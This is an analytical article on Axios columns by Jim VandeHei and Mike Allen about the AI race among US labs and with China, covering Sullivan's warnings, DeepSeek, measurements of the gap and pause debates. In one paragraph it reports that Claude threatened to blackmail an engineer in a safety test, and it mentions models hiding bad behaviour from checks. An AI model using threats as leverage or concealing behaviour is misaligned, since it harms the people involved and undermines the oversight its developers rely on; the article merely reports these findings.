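# Jim VandeHei on the AI race between companies and with China

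## The columns and Jake Sullivan's warning of January 2025

Jim VandeHei is an American journalist and the chief executive of Axios, a news company he started with Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz. It began publishing in January 2017. He and Allen write its column "Behind the Curtain", and artificial intelligence has become one of the column's main subjects. Their columns describe two races, one among American companies to build superintelligence and one between the United States and China. VandeHei and Allen argue that both races reward speed over caution.

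Superintelligence (often "superhuman intelligence" in the columns) means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most mental tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions shift. Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a podcast interview with a former Biden adviser, defines it as AI that beats humans at almost any cognitive task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. A frontier lab is a company building the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Export controls are US rules limiting the sale abroad, above all to China, of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and, in 2026, some AI models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, so anyone can download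 and run it. VandeHei and Allen usually call such models "open-source".

### The authors and their method

Both men come from Washington political reporting. VandeHei covered the White House for the Washington Post and Allen worked at Time magazine until 2006, when they left to help found Politico. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) recall a strategy of publishing scoops at sunrise, before most reporters had started work, and concede that Politico helped turn politics into entertainment. The column's name dates from those years, when Poynter (2013), a journalism news site, mentioned it as a new Politico feature. At Axios, Allen is responsible for editorial coverage and writes the flagship daily newsletters, according to *Mike Allen*, his author page at Hachette Book Group.

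A typical column consists of short bulleted items under stock labels such as "Why it matters" and "The bottom line". Much of the material comes from access to powerful people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the columnists a 38-page essay on AI risk before he published it, and they wrote it up in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The columns often leave such sources unnamed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an April column on how advisers steer President Trump, reports what "almost all CEOs privately say" about tariffs. Readers can't check this or know how many chief executives said it. When Axios launched, the Columbia Journalism Review questioned whether access was worth much with an administration that sent such mixed messages.

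In *Axios Finish Line*, VandeHei (2025) told readers that Axios has no opinion section, because people struggle to tell opinion from news when both come from one institution. He promised to cover everything from Trump to AI "clinically and unemotionally, like a doctor". "Behind the Curtain" doesn't fit that promise well, because VandeHei and Allen put interview material next to their own predictions, sometimes in adjacent bullets, without labeling which is which.

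An early version of their AI theme, "AI's doom or boom", appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in February 2024. They wrote that no technology since the atomic bomb had drawn so much money so quickly while its own creators admitted it could wipe out humanity. They reported that Amodei put the chance of that at 10% to 25%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had worked at Google, feared AI could control and obliterate people within current lifetimes. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford worried about nearer problems, such as misinformation and lost jobs. On the other side, they quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed without limits.

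The column also includes a caution from Scott Rosenberg, Axios's managing editor for technology, that doomers and enthusiasts share a self-serving belief, since both put their own work at the center of the universe. The column doesn't mention China, which was central to the story eleven months later. The closest thing to a race in it is Elon Musk hurrying to release his own model, Grok.

### The agreement with OpenAI

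On January 15, 2025, three days before the Sullivan column, Axios and OpenAI announced a three-year deal. Under the terms Axios (2025) reported, OpenAI would pay for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, ChatGPT would answer users' questions with attributed summaries of Axios stories, and Axios could build products with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI (2025) confirmed the funding in an announcement that included a statement from VandeHei. OpenAI had never funded newsrooms directly before, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). VandeHei told the site that the undisclosed sum was "significant" and that nothing Axios does depends on OpenAI. In *Axios, OpenAI go big in local*, VandeHei (2025) called AI a vital part of Axios's long-term plans, though not for reporting stories.

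The deal has since grown to thirteen newsletters and lets OpenAI train models on Axios's free articles, as the Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) reported. The review found that Axios leaves the deal out of most of its OpenAI coverage but discloses it in stories about media deals. One such story, Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), ends with a notice describing the agreement and asserting editorial independence. VandeHei told the review that the contract doesn't mention an editorial firewall because both sides took independence for granted, and that readers can judge whether the coverage is biased.

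There is evidence on his side. Axios has kept reporting damaging allegations against OpenAI, including those about ChatGPT's alleged role in teenage suicides. Still, OpenAI is paying for part of Axios's business while VandeHei, its chief executive, writes that the AI race will remake the world. Readers of the columns ought to know that, but Axios mostly does not tell them.

VandeHei and Allen do acknowledge the general problem. "Why you should be AI-obsessed", their September 2025 *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios, answers readers who had asked why they were so preoccupied with AI. They grant that every AI company and investor has a "massive incentive to hype", but argue that for the technology to disappoint, the chief executives of America's seven biggest companies would all have to be deluded about where they are spending trillions. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an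 executive can doubt the grandest forecasts and still spend if the risk of a rival being right is too great. A race would produce heavy spending whether or not the prize is real. VandeHei and Allen also describe their unusual position as columnists who run a business and talk to chief executives constantly, but do not mention that OpenAI funds some of that business.

They had a better reply a year later. Critics hear the labs' warnings as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing", they wrote in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but the labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so a warning may concern progress that outsiders cannot yet observe. That is a fair point, but it also means outsiders cannot check the warning.

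### What Sullivan asked for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser since 2021, called VandeHei and Allen three days before he left the job. "A chilling, 'catastrophic' warning", the column based on that call, ran in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on January 18, 2025. The same text led that morning's *Axios AM* newsletter under both their names (VandeHei and Allen, 2025).

Sullivan had already said much of this in public. Five days earlier, a reporter at a White House briefing asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He chose the speed at which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia, and said America had to stay ahead and shape the rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). In an October 2024 speech, reported at the time by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he observed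 that government had led the way on nuclear physics, space and the internet, while private companies drove most of the recent progress in AI. He repeated that point in the Axios interview, where he spoke with more urgency and brought four demands together.

He wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and to write the global rules for using the technology. Part of this was commercial. Sullivan recalled a conversation with Andreessen, who argued that a national security adviser should want the world's AI applications running on "American rails" rather than another country's. Sullivan thought that "a very fair point". (Andreessen, for his part, had described his discussions with the Biden administration as "absolutely horrifying".)

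The catastrophe Sullivan wanted to avoid was fairly concrete: lethal weapons in many more hands, mass disruption of jobs, and an avalanche of misinformation. He told Axios that he was no "AI doomer". In a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he took the risk of AI itself destroying humanity seriously but felt less equipped to answer it than the immediate problems. Axios put "catastrophic" in quotation marks in its headline, but none of the full sentences it quotes from him contains the word.

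His third demand was for a new relationship between government and the companies, because so much capability is now in private hands. He did not specify its form. He said it might mean guardrails, regulation and some government support, or something "more ambitious", and that some of the smartest people he knew were still working on the question.

Finally, he thought Trump should try to agree a global framework for AI with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, much as the world had done with nuclear weapons. They had little to build on. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recounts that his own administration had managed only one meeting of diplomats and experts in Geneva in 2024, which produced no significant results, and a joint statement that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement took more than a year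 to negotiate. Sullivan also considers arms control an imperfect model for AI, because the same AI model can both advance medicine and help someone kill, and because algorithms are much harder for inspectors to count than missiles. Finding out everything an algorithm can do is harder still.

In a paragraph that begins "To distill Sullivan", VandeHei and Allen write that America must "quickly perfect" a technology that many expect to surpass humans. "Quickly" is their word. When Sullivan called for speed in his October 2024 speech, as FedScoop quoted him, he meant that government should deploy AI faster for national security. Racing to build more powerful systems conflicts more with avoiding catastrophe than using existing ones sooner does, and VandeHei and Allen discussed that conflict at length in June 2025.

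Since the column moves between speakers so freely, it helps to sort its main statements by who made them.

| Statement in the column | Whose it is |
|---|---|
| Failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative" | Sullivan, quoted |
| Government and companies need "a new model of relationship" | Sullivan, quoted |
| Trump should work with Xi on a global framework | Sullivan, paraphrased |
| The next few years decide whether China or America prevails | Presented as Sullivan's warning, in the authors' words |
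| The AI race makes the Manhattan Project "seem tiny" | The authors |
| For Biden's officials, nothing mattered except beating China | The authors, paraphrasing unnamed officials |
| "There won't be one winner in this AI race" | No attribution |

### What Biden's officials said in private

The most striking claim in the Axios column comes from background conversations with Biden's "high command", not from the interview. VandeHei and Allen write that every one of these conversations came back to China, whatever officials said in public. The officials did raise ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private, the column reports, they calculated every move and every risk to keep China from winning the AI race. "Nothing else matters, they basically said," VandeHei and Allen write, and they give this as the reason for the export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

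"Basically" is doing a lot of work in that sentence. It marks a summary of several conversations, with no names, dates or quotations.

The White House's public position was broader, though it was open about the rivalry. In the *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), White House officials said Biden wanted to keep the American edge over rivals while building effective safeguards. The resulting memorandum, White House (2024), also commits the government to protecting civil rights, privacy and safety and to laying the groundwork for international governance of AI.

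The talks with Beijing are harder to dismiss than the public line, which VandeHei and Allen say readers should look past. An administration that cared only about beating China would have had little reason to spend more than a year negotiating a sentence about nuclear weapons with it. Sullivan said on The Cognitive Revolution that the administration set out to "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it did not turn into conflict. The Axios account is probably a good guide to what officials talked about most, but it goes too far if taken literally.

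### One winner or none

VandeHei and Allen open the Axios column by saying that the next few years will determine whether China or America "prevails in the AI arms race". Much further down, they write that the race will have no single winner. They predict that both countries will have very advanced AI and that other nations will build on open-source models. Once one country makes a huge advance, they write, others will soon match it, using hacking and spying to get what they cannot get through research. Their example is Russia, which soon matched the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb.

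It is unclear whose view this is. The passage has no quotation marks and no "he says", but it comes directly under the sentence in which Sullivan recommends working with Xi. His later statements fit part of it. On the podcast he said he expected no end state in which one side simply wins. When the talk then turned to who would develop AGI first, he said he would like the United States to "win that race". In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) calls the idea of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive" because the contest has no end date. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, also disputes the idea of a single finish line and a single victor, which the Trump administration had adopted in its July 2025 AI action plan.

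VandeHei and Allen stated as fact that rivals will soon match every advance. A year after their column, Sullivan, its central figure, was treating that claim as an open question. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) list the ease of copying a breakthrough among the hidden assumptions behind debates about AI.

The two halves of the column can be reconciled. A race without a finish line can still have a leader, and the lead is valuable while it lasts. Sullivan defends export controls in roughly this way, arguing that they give America an advantage at the frontier that is worth sustaining even if China never drops out. The value of the lead then depends on what "soon" means. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In a field where progress, according to the column, now comes in "months, not years",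 a four-year lead would be enormous, and it would make sense to speak of one side prevailing. A lead of a few months would justify far fewer risks. If rivals catch up mainly by theft, guarding the models may protect the lead better than building faster.

VandeHei and Allen did not say how long they thought a lead would last. Two days after the column ran, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that set off a public argument about the length of the American lead.

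## DeepSeek and how close China is

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, who runs a Chinese hedge fund. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, meaning one that tries several approaches to a problem before answering. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on published benchmarks.

The panic came a week later. DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store on Sunday, January 26, and on Monday shares of Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, fell about 17%. The drop erased $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, though the shares regained about 9% the next day.

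Investors had assumed that better AI would always need more Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek seemed to have managed with few. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), Robert Trager of Oxford University explained the sell-off as a bet on fast followers. If a company can copy the leaders cheaply and still capture much of the gain, spending ten times as much to be first makes little sense. Trager added that nobody yet knew whether this was true.

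### The $5.576 million figure

Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report that it had spent $5.576 million to train V3, the general-purpose model on which it then built R1. The company got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so the run would have taken a little under two months.

DeepSeek noted in its report that the sum left out earlier research and experiments. The sum also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, and what DeepSeek paid for its chips. Mok estimates that the company's 10,000 older A100 chips alone would have cost close to $80 million. He found no substantive evidence against the figure and thought the engineering was a significant achievement, but he thought it unfair to compare the cost of one training run with everything American companies spend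 on chips and data centers. Many people made that comparison anyway. Meyer, like others, also applied the figure to R1.

### How Axios covered it

VandeHei and Allen do not appear to have written a "Behind the Curtain" column about DeepSeek that winter, but their colleagues covered it. On January 27 *Axios AM* led with Ben Berkowitz's account of a rout that threatened to cost investors more than $1 trillion. Dan Primack, who covers venture capital, wrote in Axios' *DeepSeek resets the board* that people at Davos a week earlier had talked of a giant American lead, and that the only real question there was whether America had enough contractors to build the data centers. He now saw a possible "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on companies building AI models. That afternoon's newsletter, Axios (2025), said DeepSeek had upended the consensus on America's lead,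 but warned that nobody knew whether it had really spent so little.

Allen did raise the subject in public on January 28, when he asked Karoline Leavitt about DeepSeek at her first briefing as White House press secretary. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* reported her answer that Trump saw it as a "wake-up call" for the American AI industry and was confident of restoring American dominance. Leavitt also accused the Biden administration of having "sat on its hands", but Axios pointed out in the same story that Biden had restricted China's access to advanced chips in order to protect the American lead.

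### Two lessons in Washington

The first dispute was over those restrictions. Scott Rosenberg's Axios analysis, *Stunning breakthroughs from China's DeepSeek AI alarm U.S. rivals*, suggested that withholding chips might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity forces engineers to be inventive. Amodei concluded the opposite and called for tighter controls. Both sides could cite the same facts: DeepSeek had succeeded despite the controls, and its own chief executive had called the chip shortage a problem.

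The episode was a poor test of the export controls, because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the rules of October 2022. Washington did not close that loophole until a year later. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% so far and might need another year or two to have a significant effect. Rosenberg conceded that no one knew how advanced DeepSeek would be without the controls.

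David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, claimed that DeepSeek's success vindicated Trump's decision days earlier to rescind Biden's order on AI safety. He argued that the order had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But Meyer noted that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Sacks's argument is also weakened by the fact that OpenAI built o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match, while Biden's order was in force. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that some would use DeepSeek as a reason to eliminate domestic oversight and let the big technology companies grow more powerful (Wheeler, 2025).

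Other critics objected to describing R1 as a move in a contest at all. Andreessen had called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* argued that American executives clearly stood to gain financially from such language. Its best example is a full-page newspaper advertisement with the words "America Must Win the AI War". The defense contractor Scale AI ran it on Trump's Inauguration Day, the day DeepSeek released R1 and before the panic began. Scale's chief executive had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI three to one, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The executives' financial interest is a reason to check such figures, though it doesn't make the race story false.

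Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told the Columbia Journalism Review that headlines framed everything as China against America. In posts on X, she found DeepSeek's researchers proud of a scientific result and eager to discuss it with American peers. Public posts are weak evidence of motive, and Zhou acknowledged that Chinese executives avoid foreign reporters. Still, her criticism fits the Axios coverage, which included a good deal about America's lead but little about what DeepSeek's engineers had done.

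### "Inside China's mind on AI"

Twenty months later, VandeHei wrote about China's view without Allen in *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on September 24 ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi. He wrote that the two countries were fighting "a much different war for AI supremacy". He said America wants better AI faster because it believes that the first nation to reach superintelligence "wins everything". Chinese officials, he wrote, want AI in wide use at home, at every level of the economy, where they can monitor and steer it.

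His main evidence is China's five-year plan of March 2026, which mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a full chapter to computing power. He says the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030 and that America has nothing like it.

He also asserts that Beijing doesn't worry about white-collar job losses or rogue AI, only about AI turning against the regime. He cites a public warning by China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, about AI-driven "cognitive warfare". The warning supports the claim that Beijing fears for the regime, but not the claim that it has no other fears about AI. Four months earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two countries would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety, according to Axios (2026). VandeHei himself lists youth unemployment of 19% among China's problems and calls angry young people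 with powerful AI a threat to the government.

That figure is on his list of Chinese weaknesses that he thinks Americans overlook. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and nearly as many Chinese people are over 60 as live in the United States. Much of the country outside the big cities is poor, and house prices have been falling for five years. The economy leans on exports because demand at home is weak. Huawei's chips remain far behind Nvidia's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a sense of the effect in *The Epoch Brief*, where they report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

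VandeHei sees China's strengths as mostly physical. He cites a forecast that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as America over the next five years, and electricity is the tightest limit on American data centers. China dominates refining for 19 of 20 important minerals. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and one Chinese company, DJI, has over 70% of the drone market. He concludes that if China caught up in models and chips, it could use them across society much faster than America could.

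Adoption is the hardest strength to interpret. VandeHei notes that five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among AI models, came from Chinese firms. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies held all of the top five places in July. It also reported that American companies use Chinese models, including Airbnb for customer service and the coding startup Cursor as the foundation of its own model. So cheap Chinese models are popular with foreign developers, but that doesn't show whether China is getting AI into its own factories and offices. VandeHei gives targets for domestic adoption and figures for robot sales, but none for use.

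The column has little of the doctor's detachment VandeHei had promised readers. He writes that China is "simply crushing us", meaning America, on self-driving cars and drones.

### Half a year

VandeHei puts China's best models "about half a year" behind America's. He calls this the consensus of most experts he and his colleagues talk to, and admits there is no fully reliable way to measure it. His estimate is much more careful than Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which in July declared the commanding American lead "gone" after the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

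Several groups have tried to measure the gap. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its researcher Alexander Barry compared hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed American model first reached the same score.

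| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight model (China's GLM-5.3) and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
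| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | 93 days |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. V4 Pro was about two months behind by DeepSeek's figures, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which outsiders have never seen. On a public software test, V4 Pro solved 74% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private software test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can pick the public tests on which their models do best, and a model's training data may have included the questions. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

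CAISI turns scores into months using a method from school exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. It then looks for an earlier American model with the same ability, which for V4 Pro was GPT-5. By these estimates, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so a gap of eight months can mean a large difference in what a model can do.

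The size of the gap also depends on the skill being tested. A week after Axios declared the lead gone, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target in tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The gap is much smaller in ordinary conversation. On Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, Anthropic was rated 1,503 and China's Alibaba 1,449 in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the usual interpretation of such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time.

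The measured lag also depends on the date. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because a lag counted this way grows by a day every day until the next release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the time that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, which would cut the lag at launch to about 52 days. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use, so the labs' unreleased models could make the true gap longer or shorter.

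Half a year was a fair estimate of the gap in September, and it still holds for hacking, but by December it was too long for broad public tests. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three hand-picked models are weak evidence of a trend. Before the market shock of January 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had believed that America was two to three years ahead. The real gap was probably closer to four months, so investors were correcting an old mistake as much as reacting to a sudden Chinese advance.

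### Whether China wants the same thing

All these measurements assume that both countries have the same goal. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, doubts it. In *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in March 2026, he argued that while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers in pursuit of AGI, Chinese firms compete on efficiency, on adoption and on building AI into physical machines. A month later, he told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). His view is close to the contrast VandeHei drew six months later, but it is in tension with VandeHei's claim that both countries agree that the one with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades.

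The economist Diana Choyleva (2026), however, argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. DeepSeek supports her point, since Liang's stated ambition is AGI, a goal that Chan says Chinese policymakers do not have. Chan is describing the government, which can care mostly about adoption while some Chinese companies pursue frontier AI. VandeHei's contrast is a much more reliable guide to what the Chinese government wants than to what Chinese labs will build.

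## The June 2025 columns: China as a reason not to slow down

Fifteen months before VandeHei drew that contrast, he and Allen wrote as if China wanted superintelligence just as much as America did. In June 2025 they published three "Behind the Curtain" columns that together make their fullest case that racing China leads people to set caution aside. Some parts of that case have much better support than others.

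### "Trump's America-First AI risk"

VandeHei and Allen begin their June 2 Axios column by arguing that America must either keep its economic and AI advantages or face the possibility that communist China will dominate the world. They then lay out the theory behind Washington's wish to reach superhuman intelligence first. According to this theory, China steals American technology, both covertly and by making foreign companies partner with state-backed firms. It has talent, political will and long-term investment, but not the best chips. It uses what it learns to take over markets for products such as drones and batteries, and its cheap exports bring back more data. If China also gained a decisive advantage in AI, America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate".

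VandeHei and Allen are careful to write "the theory goes", but then use the theory to explain why the government has little interest in regulating AI, why neither party talks about lost jobs, and why Washington and Silicon Valley are merging into one "superstructure", the subject of their column three days earlier. "It can all be traced to China," they write.

They think Trump is racing badly, but they never suggest that America should stop. Export controls cost Nvidia sales and give China a reason to make its own chips, so they think America needs a bigger market in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and India. Trump's tariffs and insults were driving some of those partners away. The controls also work only if Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan agree to give up business in China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, had already told Fortune (2025) that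 the tariffs could be a "massive gift" to China.

Administration advisers replied that Trump would end up with a coalition on better terms. An unnamed OpenAI official also praised the administration's AI diplomacy, saying "They get it." The column did not disclose Axios's deal with OpenAI.

### "The scariest AI reality"

A week later VandeHei and Allen wrote in Axios that AI companies don't know exactly why their models do what they do. This is the best-supported claim in the three columns. A large language model learns its behavior from enormous amounts of text instead of following instructions that engineers write, so engineers can see what it produces but cannot fully trace why. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved" interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Amodei called the lack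 of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. In a safety test with fictional emails, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer over an affair, and the company could not fully explain why. VandeHei and Allen also asked ChatGPT to explain the problem, and had a human at OpenAI confirm the answer.

The companies argue that they can control a technology without fully understanding it. The column also cites a finding by Apple researchers that the reasoning models of early 2025 failed completely on sufficiently complex problems, which made those models look less threatening. But the gap in understanding remained when "Behind the Curtain" returned to the subject in Axios in September 2026. By then every frontier lab had a team working on the problem, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that checking models for hidden bad behavior was "starting to get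 really hard".

In the June 9 column, VandeHei and Allen write that "they're convinced" the risk is worth taking to get the best models before China does. "They" seems to mean the government, the companies and the general public, and the column cites nobody for the claim. VandeHei and Allen also describe *AI 2027*, a scenario by researchers including former OpenAI employees, in which nobody wants to slow down even after signs of acute danger because China might not. They call the scenario "wholly speculative".

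### The argument in steps

"What if they're right?", published in Axios on June 16, joins the ignorance to the race. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Companies do not fully understand their models. This is evidence, since their own leaders admit it.
2. Some of the people building AI think it has a substantial chance of ending in disaster. This is evidence of what they believe, but the probabilities are guesses.
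3. Shareholders, bosses and the government press the companies to be first. This is plausible, but VandeHei and Allen give no source.
4. Companies tell a few officials what their models can do, and they do so voluntarily. That was a fact in June 2025.
5. A White House that fears China might reject all restraints. This is conjecture, which VandeHei and Allen introduce with "It's not hard to imagine".
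6. Even if America stopped, China would have to stop too. This follows if either country's AI could cause a global disaster. Whether China would stop is conjecture.

VandeHei and Allen define p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and report up to 20% for Elon Musk and, as in their 2024 column, 10% to 25% for Amodei. They turn this into a chance of "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5" that AI wipes out the species, and ask whether readers would board a plane at those odds. But both men's estimates have also been reported as covering broader events than extinction. A week earlier, VandeHei and Allen had quoted Musk as giving 10% to 20% "that it goes bad". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes Amodei's range as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, and notes that some people count the collapse of civilization as doom. When VandeHei asked Amodei for his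 p(doom) on stage in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later, Hubinger gave an estimate for extinction specifically, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

Experts also disagree widely. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The plane comparison still holds, because few people would board a plane with even a 2% chance of crashing. But it assumes that passengers can choose not to fly, and people who fear China doubt that America has a similar choice.

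Vance stated this doubt in a May 2025 interview in Rome, Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. Asked whether the government could stop an out-of-control AI, he said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. VandeHei and Allen use the remark to show why a pause is hard, which is fair, but Vance did not say that he would refuse a pause if China agreed to one.

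VandeHei answered that question in an *Axios AM* item of June 2026, responding to Anthropic's suggestion of a global pause. He gave the United States and China "zero chance" of agreeing to something "impossible-to-enforce", but offered no evidence on enforcement. At about the same time, Trump and Xi put AI on the agenda of their Beijing summit, as the Washington Examiner's *The AI race America can actually win* (2026) noted. Putting AI on an agenda is far from agreeing to a pause, but VandeHei was very confident in putting the chance at zero.

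### What Washington did

The June 9 column pointed to a provision in Trump's "Big, Beautiful Bill" that would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters argued that the ban would help the United States compete with China. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare essay by two law professors (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), quotes the leader of one technology trade group calling the ban "important in the race against China". The Senate nonetheless removed it in early July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, a margin that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set out to explain in *AI #123*.

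So the race did not settle the matter, even though leaders of both parties in Congress talked about it. But the vote only protected state laws, and the administration kept attacking them by other means. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* notes that California, by contrast, enacted a transparency law aimed at frontier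 companies.

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, revived the ban in a shorter form as part of a bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their draft would override state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft covered state laws on developing AI models and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. By November Trahan wanted stricter state laws to survive. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of that month that none of the main attempts to override state laws had become law.

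The White House also proved more open to restraint than VandeHei and Allen had imagined. In February 2025 Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding ways to hack software, officials discussed a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026). Federal law still required none of this, but officials who wanted to beat China had changed their minds once the danger was concrete. Axios reported a similar change in Senator Ted Cruz, who put beating China ahead of AI safety rules in September 2025 and told the public a year later that guardrails were needed.

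### When racing pays

VandeHei and Allen describe a trap in which each country races because the other might. Whether the trap exists depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. The table below illustrates this with made-up scores, where higher is better. In the middle column, racing carries no danger. In the right-hand column, there is a 10% chance of disaster if either or both countries race. Each country loses 20 points in a disaster, so the risk lowers its average score by 2 points.

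| Choices | No danger (A, B) | Shared danger (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B careful | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| A careful, B races | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If there is no danger, country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

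With the shared danger, A's best choice depends on what B does. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by racing. If B races, A faces the disaster either way and does slightly better by racing too (0 instead of −1). When both countries are careful or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone. Vance's question about whether China would pause therefore matters here, whereas in the middle column America would race regardless.

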